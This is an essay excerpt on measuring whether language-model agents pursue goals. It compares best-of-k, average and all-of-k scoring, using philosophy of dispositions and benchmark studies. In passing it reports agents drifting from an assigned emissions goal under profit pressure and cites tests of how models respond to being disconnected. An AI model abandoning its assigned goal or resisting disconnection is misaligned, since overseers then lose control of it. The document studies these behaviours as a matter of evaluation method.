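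Vetter's account can accommodate part of this result. We can say without contradiction that the agent can keep the report and can delete it, just as a coin can land heads and can land tails. But people usually ascribe a goal to an agent to predict what it will do, and ascribing both goals here doesn't help them predict the next run.

### How far the replies reach

One reply is to subtract the score that a random policy would get. This corrects the score of the button-presser, which falls to zero, and that of the folder agent if the baseline is a coin toss. But when k is large, the baseline is close to the maximum score. In the button task, a perfect agent beats the random program by only 12 points on best-of-20, compared with 90 points on the average score.

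Rescaling the result so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1 creates a different problem. An agent that presses the right button 15% of the time, barely more often than chance, would score 0.68 on best-of-20 but 0.06 on the average across runs.

The baseline also depends on the task. Random text almost never repairs a software library, and an agent with a 50% chance of getting each of 32 steps right would complete them all about once in four billion attempts. Luck is a serious worry when a task has only a few possible outcomes, but it can't plausibly explain the three completed attacks by Mythos Preview.

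Testers can also fix k in advance, which stops them from running an agent until it succeeds and then reporting the success. An agent with a success rate of 5% will succeed eventually, but it has only a 40% chance of doing so within ten runs. Choosing k sets a threshold for the success rate. An agent is more likely than not to succeed at least once if its rate is above 21% for k = 3, 6.7% for k = 10 or 0.7% for k = 100. Nothing about the agent determines which threshold is right. In safety work, testers can base k on a company's estimate of how many times it will run the agent. Studies of goal-directedness usually have no such estimate to use.

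The most demanding reply is to count a success only if the agent aimed at it. David Lewis dealt similarly with the styrofoam dish that breaks only because a bystander tears it apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that fragility is a disposition to break through a certain direct and standard process, which excludes the bystander. A transcript may show whether the agent looked for the fault, tested a repair and corrected it, or reached the result some other way. Raghavendra and colleagues searched their agents' commands for signs that they had looked up solutions online. They found four suspicious runs out of 210, and all four failed. If one had passed, the tester would have had to decide whether to count it as a success.

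This requirement removes the random program and most flukes, but it changes what the tester is measuring. Failed runs can also show aiming, as the failed Django run did, so if aiming is the evidence, the tester has to examine every run and can't set the failures aside as best-of-k does. The requirement also doesn't fully answer the objection about opposed goals, because the folder agent might give careful reasons for keeping the report in one run and equally careful reasons for deleting it in the next.

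Even one success is good evidence that the agent can pursue the goal if success by chance is unlikely, k was fixed in advance and the transcript shows the agent aiming at the goal. One genuine instance under realistic conditions is enough to show that a harmful behaviour can occur in use, whether or not the agent aimed at it. Neither finding shows that the agent tends to behave this way, because an agent that does so in 1 run out of 100 can pass the same test as one that does so in 99.

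## The view that the average rate is the disposition

The average separates those two agents, since one scores 1% and the other 99%. People who favour it hold that a tendency comes in degrees, and that the degree is how often the behaviour occurs when the agent has the chance. On this view, the agent that fixed the bug in seven runs out of ten tends to fix it to a degree of about 0.7, and nobody has to decide whether it really pursues the fix.

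Using the average rate also resolves the problem with the folder agent, which had two opposite goals under best-of-10 scoring. Its average rates are 0.5 for keeping the report and 0.5 for deleting it. These can't contradict each other, because the rates of two mutually exclusive outcomes never add up to more than 1.

For independent runs of a single task, the average success rate keeps all the information the runs give about p, the probability that a run succeeds, and the order of the successes adds none. Best-of-k and all-of-k scores can be calculated from p for any k. Estimating p from a best-of-k score is difficult in practice, since a best-of-5 score between 0.99 and 1 fits any p above about 0.60.

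The average also gives expected consequences directly. Suppose an agent handles refund requests, and each success saves a company $4 while each failure costs $10 to fix. At p = 0.7 the company loses 20 cents per request on average, and it breaks even at p = 0.714. Unlike the formulas for best-of-k and all-of-k, this calculation is correct even if the runs affect one another. The average isn't enough when harms don't add up, for example if one failure would bankrupt the company.

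### Dispositions as proportions

The main philosophical support for this view comes from Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). Some philosophers had tried to deal with masks by making the condition more exact, such as a drop from one metre onto a surface of a given hardness. Manley and Wasserman argued that this doesn't work. Breaking under one exact condition isn't enough to make something fragile, because a concrete block with one weak corner can break under one and still not be fragile. Fragility doesn't require breaking under every such condition either, because a crystal glass that survived one particular kind of fall but broke in all the others would still be fragile. They also pointed out that "it would break if dropped" is either true or false, whereas fragility comes in degrees.

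Their solution was the "suitable proportion" of cases described earlier. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts the central idea but finds a problem in how they count cases. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. No kind of fall would definitely break it, so if only kinds that would definitely break it counted, the plate would not be fragile at all, which is absurd. Most language-model agents resemble this plate, because few are certain to succeed at any task of realistic difficulty.

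Vetter's remedy is to count each possible fall, together with its outcome, as a separate case, so that the plate breaks in 99% of cases. If each run of an agent is one such case, the proportion of cases in which it succeeds is its success rate, which the average over k runs estimates. Vetter also discusses an earlier remedy from Manley and Wasserman, who would keep the kinds of fall and ask whether the object would *probably* break in each. They added that a kind of fall with a very high chance of breaking the object should count for more towards its fragility than one with a moderately high chance. The simplest way to do this is to weight each kind by its chance of breaking the object, which again produces an average.

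Karl Popper had taken a related view in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959), where he treated a probability as a kind of disposition. On this view, a fair die's one-in-six chance of showing a given face is a tendency to produce that face in about a sixth of repeated throws. Such a tendency has a degree and needs no threshold, and an agent's p seems a natural example.

But Popper attributed the propensity to the whole experimental arrangement, including the way the die is thrown, and not to the die alone. By the same reasoning, the bug-fixing agent's figure of 0.7 belongs to the model, scaffold, decoding settings and task together. Changing any of these may change the figure, so attributing the tendency to the agent itself requires a further argument.

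### What "suitable proportion" leaves open

Vetter asks what the proportion of cases has to be suitable for, and objects that the standard is so flexible that it tells us very little. Fred, one of Manley and Wasserman's examples, is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings. Vetter thinks a typical fragile object breaks in at least 70% of the falls it could have, but the figure may be below 1% if the cases include every situation the object could be in. The suitable proportion can therefore lie almost anywhere between none and all of the cases.

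Fred's case suggests that the threshold depends on what the rate is compared with. Most people almost never become violent, so doing so on a third of evenings is remarkable. A success rate of one third at fixing bugs might be remarkable for one agent and poor for another, depending on how hard the bugs are and what the agent is capable of.

Someone who defends the average can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting only the degree, but they still have to choose which cases to include and how much weight to give each. Falls can differ continuously in height and angle, so there are infinitely many possible falls, and a proportion of them is defined only relative to some weighting. For agents, testers set the weighting when they select tasks. An agent that fixes every Python bug and no Java bugs averages 90% on a benchmark with nine Python bugs for each Java bug, and 50% on one with equal numbers.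 A company can choose the mix that matches its own work, but it's not clear what would make one mix right for measuring the agent's disposition.

### Averaging over many occasions

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human character. Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that people's behavior in one situation poorly predicts their behavior in another. The correlations he reviewed seldom exceeded about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many psychologists took this as evidence that broad traits, such as honesty, explain little of what people do.

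Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single occasion is a poor measurement, much as a single question makes a poor exam. He collected records of people's behaviour and feelings over many days. Records from single days correlated weakly with each other, but averages over many days correlated strongly.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be, shows why:

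r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two single occasions, and r_k is the correlation between two averages of k occasions each. If r is 0.2, averaging over ten occasions raises the correlation to 2/2.8, or 0.71. This is because a fifth of the variance in single observations comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from the occasion. Averaging ten observations leaves the first part at 0.2 and reduces the second from 0.8 to 0.08, so lasting differences make up 0.2 out of 0.28. The formula assumes that all pairs of occasions are equally correlated.

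The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a tester compares many agents on one task, and their success rates have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Single runs then correlate at about 0.05, averages of ten runs at 0.33, and averages of about 50 runs at 0.71. So agents can differ in real and lasting ways even when the correlation between single runs is low.

In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake pointed out an important gap in Epstein's argument. Averaging over repeated occasions of the same kind can show that behaviour is stable over time, but not that it is consistent across different kinds of situation. A student who is always on time for lectures may still regularly hand in essays late. Running an agent ten times on the same bug is like observing that student at ten lectures, which is another reason to vary the task.

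### Measuring AI propensities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues agree that a tendency has a degree, but they object to measuring it by the raw rate, which depends on the mixture of situations in the test. One of their examples is a model that prefers red objects to blue ones and has to pick the pot with more money. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but only a strong preference does if the blue pot holds $200. A model with a mild preference for red would fail the first kind of question and pass the second, so its average could be anything from 0% to 100% depending on how many of each the tester included.

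Their model instead gives each question an "ideal band" of propensity, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u. A system with propensity θ succeeds with a probability proportional to

σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a controls how steep it is. The first factor is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. They scale the product so that success is certain in the middle of the band and has a probability of about one half at the limits. If the upper limit is infinite, so that more is never worse, the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities. They then find the value of θ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. The result is still one number per system, but it should not change merely because the test contains more questions of one kind.

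To test the method, they used system prompts to push twelve language models towards one end or the other of a scale from −3 to +3 on four propensities: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. Some correlations were lower, such as 0.12 for one model on introversion.

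They also tried to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored the predictions by the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text supplied, the score averaged 0.67 to 0.69 when the predictor used only ratings of the capabilities each question demanded. Adding a rating for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the score to between 0.69 and 0.70. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensity ratings improved predictions by 0.019 on average when the predictor had not seen the benchmark before, but brought no significant gain when it had.

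These gains are small. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the procedure, the added inputs were ratings of the questions, not the θ estimated for each model. The result therefore supports the claim that propensities affect success more strongly than the claim that a level measured on one test carries over to another.

Romero and colleagues extended the approach in October 2026 to 28 propensities, including altruism and the need for power. They spread the questions for each propensity over ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, which partly addresses Mischel and Peake's objection. They designed each question to separate two neighbouring levels of the scale, and asked a language model to judge each question's band without seeing the intended one. Its answer matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.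 An error of one level matters because the questions are meant to separate neighbouring levels. This check covered only the questions, so it doesn't yet show how well the battery measures any AI system.

### Averages in two studies of goal pursuit

Studies of whether agents stick to an assigned goal often report averages over runs. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment portfolio. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while emails and news articles pressed it to pursue profit. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in line with the goal, compared with a baseline run without such pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The paper reports the mean score over 20 random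 seeds for each condition and doesn't state a sampling temperature.

Their statistic differs slightly from a plain average because they count negative scores as zero. Suppose the share an agent invests in line with its goal is 10 percentage points below the baseline in ten runs and 10 points above it in the other ten. The average change is zero, but the reported drift is 0.05. Counting negative scores as zero suits their purpose, since they care only about movement away from the goal, but it means that random variation alone can produce a positive score.

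The average also covers only some of the possible variation. In some experiments, the agent had to pursue profit for a while before returning to the goal of low emissions. To reduce variance, Arike and colleagues continued all 20 runs for a model from a single recording of that first phase. The average therefore shows how the model tends to continue from that one history, and another history might have given a different figure.

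In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used more runs and a simpler task. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through a grid with walls to reach a goal square. For each combination of five grid sizes and six wall densities, they ran the model ten times on each of ten grids, for a total of 3,000 runs. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Their main statistic is the share of moves that were optimal, calculated for each run and then averaged over runs and grids. This average fell as the grids became larger and the walls denser.

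In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in the grid. The agent picked it up in 17% of about 100 runs and reached the goal in 98.9%. Best-of-20 would put its tendency to collect the key at 98%, nearly the same as its tendency to reach the goal. The averages describe the agent much more sensibly, as one that nearly always reaches the goal and is sometimes distracted on the way.

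Evaluators also have to choose which average to use. When the grid had two equally short paths, one of them with a useless key on it, the agent made slightly more optimal moves than without the key (76.0% against 74.3%) but reached the goal slightly less often (71.4% against 75.5%). With about 100 pairs of runs, these differences could easily be chance, but they show how the same runs might look more goal-directed by one average and less so by another.

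### Equal averages from different tendencies

The most serious problem with the average is that it can be the same for an agent with a moderate tendency in every condition and an agent with a full tendency in some conditions and none in others. Agents A and B are examples of the two kinds, and both average 0.7. This can also happen within a single task, where a mean drift score of 0.5 could come from an agent that misdirects half its budget in every run or from one that misdirects all of it in half the runs.

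With B, a company can give the three failing kinds of task to someone else and have a perfectly reliable agent for the rest. Sorting the tasks doesn't help with A, but retrying them can. This difference also bears on Vetter's argument for counting every possible fall as a separate case. She prefers a single proportion because it is simpler than using one for the kinds of fall and another for the outcomes within each kind, and she leaves it to opponents to show that the extra structure explains anything. For agents it does, because it predicts what will happen when someone repeats a task.

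A defender of the average can answer that testers should report a separate average for each condition. Popper's own argument supports this. He imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on a certain face a quarter of the time, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. That face makes up about a quarter of the whole series, but its chance on each fair throw is still a sixth. The propensity depends on the conditions that produce the throw, so an average over a mixture of conditions may not match the propensity under any of them.

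Mischel moved in the same direction when he and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that stable patterns of "if this situation, then that behaviour" are part of personality. For example, two children may be equally aggressive on average, but one lashes out when peers tease him and the other when adults warn him.

Arike and colleagues' results show how much separate averages can reveal. In the 20 runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt merely stated its goal of maximising profit, its drift score under pressure was above 0.9. In the 240 runs where it had to return to the goal of low emissions and its prompt stressed following the instructions exactly, it never drifted in what it bought. A single average would describe the model's behaviour in neither situation, whether all 260 runs were pooled (about 0.07) or the two groups were weighted equally (above 0.45).

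Testers then have to decide which differences count as different conditions, and one way is to check which of them change the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues rotated, mirrored and transposed their grids, and swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference to how often the agent reached the goal or how many of its moves were optimal. It seems reasonable to pool grids that differ only in these ways, while reporting results for different sizes and wall densities separately.

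But the splitting has to stop before each condition contains only one run. If a tester described every run completely, including each token drawn, every condition would have a success rate of 0 or 1, and the rates could no longer show degrees of tendency. It is sensible to use only conditions that the tester can specify before the run begins, such as the task, the prompt and the tools. Each split also leaves fewer runs per condition. Twenty runs split evenly among four conditions leave five in each, and five successes in five are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success probability p above about 48%.

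Separate averages also don't show which of two agents is more goal-directed overall, unless one agent does at least as well as the other in every condition. Otherwise someone has to decide how much weight to give each condition, which "suitable proportion" doesn't specify.

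## The view that a goal must be pursued on every run

If an agent fails in one run out of ten, averaging gives it a score of 0.9, so the failure counts as a small deduction. People who favour all-of-k can argue that the failed run casts doubt on whether the agent has the goal at all. When Janet wants a mango but stays at home, there is a reason, such as tiredness or a stronger desire. Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder keeps an old report in nine runs and deletes it in the tenth, although the request, files and settings were the same and only the random draw of tokens differed. An agent that drops its goal only because of a random draw doesn't seem to be guided by that goal.

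The argument is that if the agent kept the report because it had the goal of keeping it, that goal should explain why it kept the report rather than deleting it. But the agent supposedly had the same goal in the tenth run, when it deleted the report. Only the random draw differed between that run and the other nine, so the draw, not the goal, explains the difference.

The argument that a goal must be pursued on every run is convincing for an agent that keeps the report half the time. Its all-of-10 score is about 0.1% for keeping the report and the same for deleting it, so a tester would attribute neither goal, whereas best-of-10 led the tester to attribute both. The argument is weaker for an agent that keeps the report in nine runs out of ten. Loading a die can explain why it often lands on six, even if it sometimes doesn't, and a goal could similarly explain why the report survives in 90%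 of runs instead of 50%. The runs in which the agent deletes the report would then show only that something besides the goal also affects what it does.

### A score from customer service

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced all-of-k to agent testing in *τ-bench* for a practical purpose, to test customer-service agents. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop who wants, for example, an earlier flight. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's records and must follow a policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

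A company that uses such an agent can't pick the best of eight refunds, because each one goes to a different customer. Sierra, which created the benchmark, says the benchmark measures whether an agent can complete a task consistently, as well as whether it can complete it once. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its all-of-8 score on the shop tasks was only about 25%. If its success rate had been the same on every shop task, that score would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

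Later works, including *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, have used the same benchmark. Those figures are now out of date, but the gap remains. *E-Bench* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer models on tasks that require exact changes to a product's data. Kimi-K3 scored 87.62% on best-of-3 and 58.82% on all-of-3, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.97% and 57.59%. All-of-k scores can also differ widely when best-of-k scores are similar. According to *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), scores on another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, spanned 44 points on all-of-5 but only 7 on best-of-5.

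None of this shows that an agent must succeed on every run to have a goal. A company wants every refund to be right regardless of what causes the errors, so its demand for reliability doesn't depend on whether the agent has a goal. An all-of-k score, which requires success on all k runs, can test for goal-directedness only if there is a separate reason to think that having a goal requires pursuing it consistently across runs.

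### Stability as a condition for having a goal

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, offer part of such a reason. They observe that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act, and they argue that language models have inner representations. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

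Whether a model has desires then depends on its dispositions to act. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial question is whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. So a model could represent the board perfectly and still have no desire to win, for instance if its moves helped one side in one game and the other side in the next. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models' behavior in games suggests the rich planning that desires require, but that the evidence isn't decisive.

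"Stable enough" is a weaker requirement than success on every run. A tendency can be stable at 95% if repeated tests keep giving about that figure. Their question leads to an all-of-k requirement only with the added assumption that a single unexplained exception makes the goal a worse explanation than some rival. For an agent that repairs software in 95% of its runs, it's hard to think of a rival explanation that does better.

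Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that we must be able to identify a system as the same agent over time before we can describe it as planning or pursuing goals. This requires, among other things, persistence (the agent remains recognisably the same from one instance to the next) and consistency (its objectives and actions don't contradict one another). They regard these as necessary for agency, though not sufficient. Because sampling is random, the same prompts and scaffold can produce quite different outputs. When that happens, Perrier and Bennett doubt whether there was ever an agent beyond the model's random output.

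One reply is that different outputs don't always indicate different goals. A poker player may bluff at random because that is a good way to win, and two runs of an agent may search a codebase in different ways and arrive at the same repair. The argument works only when the outputs suggest different goals, as with the agent that sometimes keeps the report and sometimes deletes it. Harmless differences in method don't affect an all-of-k score, which depends only on the result of each run. But the score also penalises a run in which the agent kept trying and failed, perhaps because it lacked the ability.

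Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure properties such as persistence before, during and after deployment. They don't themselves propose a test that requires an agent to pursue a goal on every run. They also acknowledge that several accounts treat agency as a matter of degree, which fits poorly with letting a single failed run decide the result.

### Glasses that survive a blow

A fragile object can survive a fall by chance, as Vetter's plate does about one time in a hundred because it has a 99% chance of breaking in any fall. If a hundred such plates were each dropped once, the chance of them all breaking would be only 37%, even though all of them are fragile. If goal-directedness is a disposition of this kind, an agent can have it and still occasionally fail, by chance, to pursue its goal.

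A defender of all-of-k could answer that some dispositions tolerate far fewer exceptions than fragility does. A watch that lets in water on one dive in 20 isn't waterproof. How many exceptions are compatible with pursuing a goal seems to depend on the goal. We readily accept that someone wants to learn the piano even if she skips some of her practice, but someone who has to keep a secret fails if she reveals it in one conversation out of 20.

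All-of-k therefore works best for goals of never doing something. For these goals, it also fits the practical case for best-of-k, because the chance of obeying a rule on all k runs is 1 minus the chance of breaking it at least once. Even so, a failure doesn't prove that the agent lacked the goal, just as letting in one shot doesn't prove that a goalkeeper wasn't trying to keep them all out.

### Why agents succeed only some of the time

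The argument about random draws assumes that nothing else explains why an agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 36% of the tasks in all ten runs, about 42% in only some runs and about 22% in none.

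They then changed one possible cause at a time, with three runs of each task. The table gives the all-of-3 scores.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Qwen-3VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
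| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| A plan based on earlier runs, added to the clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% |

The researchers first set the temperature to zero and prevented request batching from affecting the results. If random draws had been the only cause of inconsistency, each model would then have solved each task either every time or never, and its all-of-3 score would have equalled its average. But OpenCUA still averaged 25.9%, well above its all-of-3 score of 18.0%. Something outside the model must have varied between runs, presumably small details of what the computer displayed. Setting the temperature to zero also made Qwen less reliable.

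The second change relates to a criticism in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) that τ-bench tests consistency without varying the conditions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position, none of which affected the tasks. Claude's score fell by a statistically significant amount, while the changes for GPT-5 and Kimi could be due to chance. These failures have a cause in the agent's circumstances, but a defender of all-of-k could reasonably argue that new wallpaper is hardly a better reason to drop a goal than a random draw.

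Unclear instructions are a much better excuse for failing on some runs. One task was to make Times New Roman the default font. An agent changed the default for the open document, but the checking program accepted only a change for all future documents. In another task, an agent was told to "add a note" to a slide and added a comment, but the program checked for speaker notes. An agent that chooses one reasonable reading in one run and another in the next is still pursuing the goal of doing what the user asked.

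The gains from clearer instructions should be interpreted with some caution, because the researchers used the checking programs to help write those instructions. One task asked for five addresses, but its checking program accepted exactly three. The agent failed all three runs with the original instruction and passed all three runs with a new one that asked for three addresses. It had originally scored zero even though it was trying to do what the user wanted.

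The argument about random draws fits differences between plans most closely. Even with clear instructions, agents chose different plans in different runs, and some plans were more likely to fail. Guidance drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but hurt Claude. Picking a poor plan by chance makes an agent less reliable, but the agent is still choosing among ways to reach the goal.

### Failures on every attempt

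Some failures recur too regularly for random draws to be the main explanation. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of 97 tasks in industrial quality control. Every task involves a series of analyses, some of which make sense only if an earlier check succeeds. In 18 tasks, a check fails and the agent should switch to a different analysis. For example, if a chart shows that a production process is unstable, the agent should look for the cause before it calculates how well the process meets its specification. On their first attempts at these 18 tasks, the agents went ahead with that calculation in 216 of 234 runs.

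Eleven of the 13 agents scored zero on all-of-3 for these tasks, and the best agent passed only two of the 18 tasks on all three runs. Eight of the eleven also scored zero on best-of-3, so each failed all 54 of its runs. If the runs were independent, 54 failures would put the 95% upper limit on an agent's average success rate at about 7%.

These agents seem to have a persistent tendency to continue with a task. In a related task, where the right response to a failed check was to stop, all 13 agents calculated that the factory inspectors' judgements were too inconsistent to rely on, then analysed production data that depended on them. GPT-6 Astra called the failed check "the decisive project finding" and ran four more analyses.

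Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that a justified early stop would count as finishing the task. Across all the tasks, Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or switch rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Astra was evidently able to stop in many of the cases where it had carried on without that instruction. The other 12 agents still got fewer than half of the decisions to stop or switch right.

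Under this strict scoring, an agent fails if it performs a forbidden calculation, even if its report sets the result aside. Experts reviewed 32 such failures and found that 15 of the reports left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. Some of these agents may have been pursuing the goal of a sound report throughout.

The argument about random draws doesn't apply to an agent that fails in the same way every time. A different goal, such as finishing the whole analysis, might explain its consistent behaviour well. All-of-k gives this agent the same score as one that makes the right decision on every run but one.

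### How the choice of k decides the verdict

An agent with a success rate of 0.95 has a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row and a 0.6% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. A tester who requires success on all k runs would probably conclude that this agent has the goal if k = 10, and would almost certainly conclude that it doesn't if k = 100. To have a better than even chance of passing, an agent needs a success rate above 79% for k = 3, 93.3% for k = 10 and 99.3% for k = 100. These thresholds mirror those for best-of-k, and again nothing about the agent determines which value of k is right.

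If "every run" means every possible run, there is no need to choose a number of runs, k, but only an agent with a success rate of exactly 1 would qualify. Hardly any language-model agent would then have goals. At any temperature above zero, every token has some probability unless the sampler excludes the unlikely ones, so there is nearly always some chance that a run will go wrong.

A defender of this view must therefore choose a finite k. For independent runs of a single task, this is equivalent to setting a minimum success rate, and all-of-k ranks agents in the same order as the average does. The view then differs from the previous one only in its high threshold. With several tasks, the two scores can still rank agents differently, as they do for agents A and B.

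METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The stricter threshold shortened the horizon by a factor of about 11.

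These horizons come from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, so they aren't all-of-k scores. But an agent with an 80% success rate has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If tasks of the same length were equally hard for the model, it would have a roughly even chance of completing a 27-minute task three times in a row. For an even chance of ten successes in a row, the task would have to be shorter.

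### What a score of zero hides

Suppose one agent succeeds in 19 of 20 runs and another in none. With the unbiased estimate, both get an all-of-20 score of zero, so a tester can't use that score to distinguish an agent that nearly always pursues the goal from one that never does.

Testers can fix this by also reporting how often all k runs fail, which is 1 minus best-of-k. On a single task, this figure is 0 for the agent with 19 successes and 1 for the agent with none. Across a benchmark, the two figures together give the share of tasks that the agent always, sometimes and never solves. Among the 11 agents that scored zero on the quality-control tasks above, eight failed every run on all 18 tasks, whereas GPT-5.6-sol did so on only 16. The difference can be much larger. In the Thinkingbox results, Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same number of tasks that they passed on every run,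 but Opus 4.6 failed every run on about seven times as many tasks as Kimi-K3.

An agent that succeeds once in 20 runs and one that succeeds 19 times both fall into the "sometimes" class, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared the number of successes on each task. When they gave Kimi K2.5 clearer instructions, the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by a net nine, which could have been chance. Its average number of successes per task rose by 0.14 out of three, which was statistically significant. The all-of-3 score had missed part of the improvement.

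## The view that the spread matters more than any single score

Best-of-k, the average and all-of-k each reduce a set of runs to one number. Some researchers prefer to report how the runs differ.

The psychologist William Fleeson took this approach to people in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). He had volunteers describe their current behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait, from very outgoing to very withdrawn. Yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable, and some people consistently varied more than others. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Epstein had averaged over occasions to remove the variation between them, but Fleeson treated it as part of what a person is like.

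On a single pass/fail task, the spread adds no information beyond the success rate, because a success rate of p means each result has a variance of p(1 − p). The spread does add information when results are graded on a scale. For example, the two investment agents have the same mean drift, but the one that misdirects half its budget every time has a variance of 0, and the other has a variance of 0.25. The spread also adds information when a tester compares several tasks or several wordings of one task.

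### Three parts of an agent's error

Suppose a tester words the bug-fixing request in several equivalent ways and scores each run 1 for success and 0 for failure. The goal calls for a 1 every time, so the mean squared error is the failure rate, which has three parts:

1 − m = (1 − m)² + V + W

Here m is the success rate averaged over the wordings. The first part, (1 − m)², is the consistent deviation, or how far the agent's average result is from the goal. V is the variance of the success rate between wordings, and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt.

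The table compares two agents on two wordings.

| Success rates | Consistent deviation | Between wordings | Between runs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 with both wordings | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 with one, 0.4 with the other | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Both agents average 0.7. A tester who used only one wording would conclude, depending on the wording, that the second agent always fixes the bug or that it usually fails to.

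### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving so erratically that they pursue no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

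error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals are sums over all the questions, and the total error is the squared bias plus the variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a score of 1 means its average answer is right and all of its error comes from variance.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all released in 2025. The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-Bench-Verified (software issues), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

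The sources of variance differ between tests. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and drew three answers with each set, so the variance combines differences between prompts with differences between runs. On the coding and safety tests, they repeated the same prompt.

For multiple-choice questions, their main results use a version of the measure based on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Squared error, which is easier to interpret, gave qualitatively similar results, and they used it for the coding tasks.

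### What the measure adds to a success rate

Under squared error, a pass/fail task with success rate p has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, equals p, the success rate on that task. An agent that fixes a bug 95% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.95, and one that fixes it 5% of the time has 0.05, so a high score does not show that an agent lacks the goal.

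With several tasks, the measure becomes

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

where each sum runs over the tasks. This is the probability that a failed run, picked at random from all the failures, would succeed if the tester repeated it. It is 0.7 for agent A, which has the same success rate on every task, and 0 for agent B, which fails only on tasks that it always fails. So it separates two agents that the average can't.

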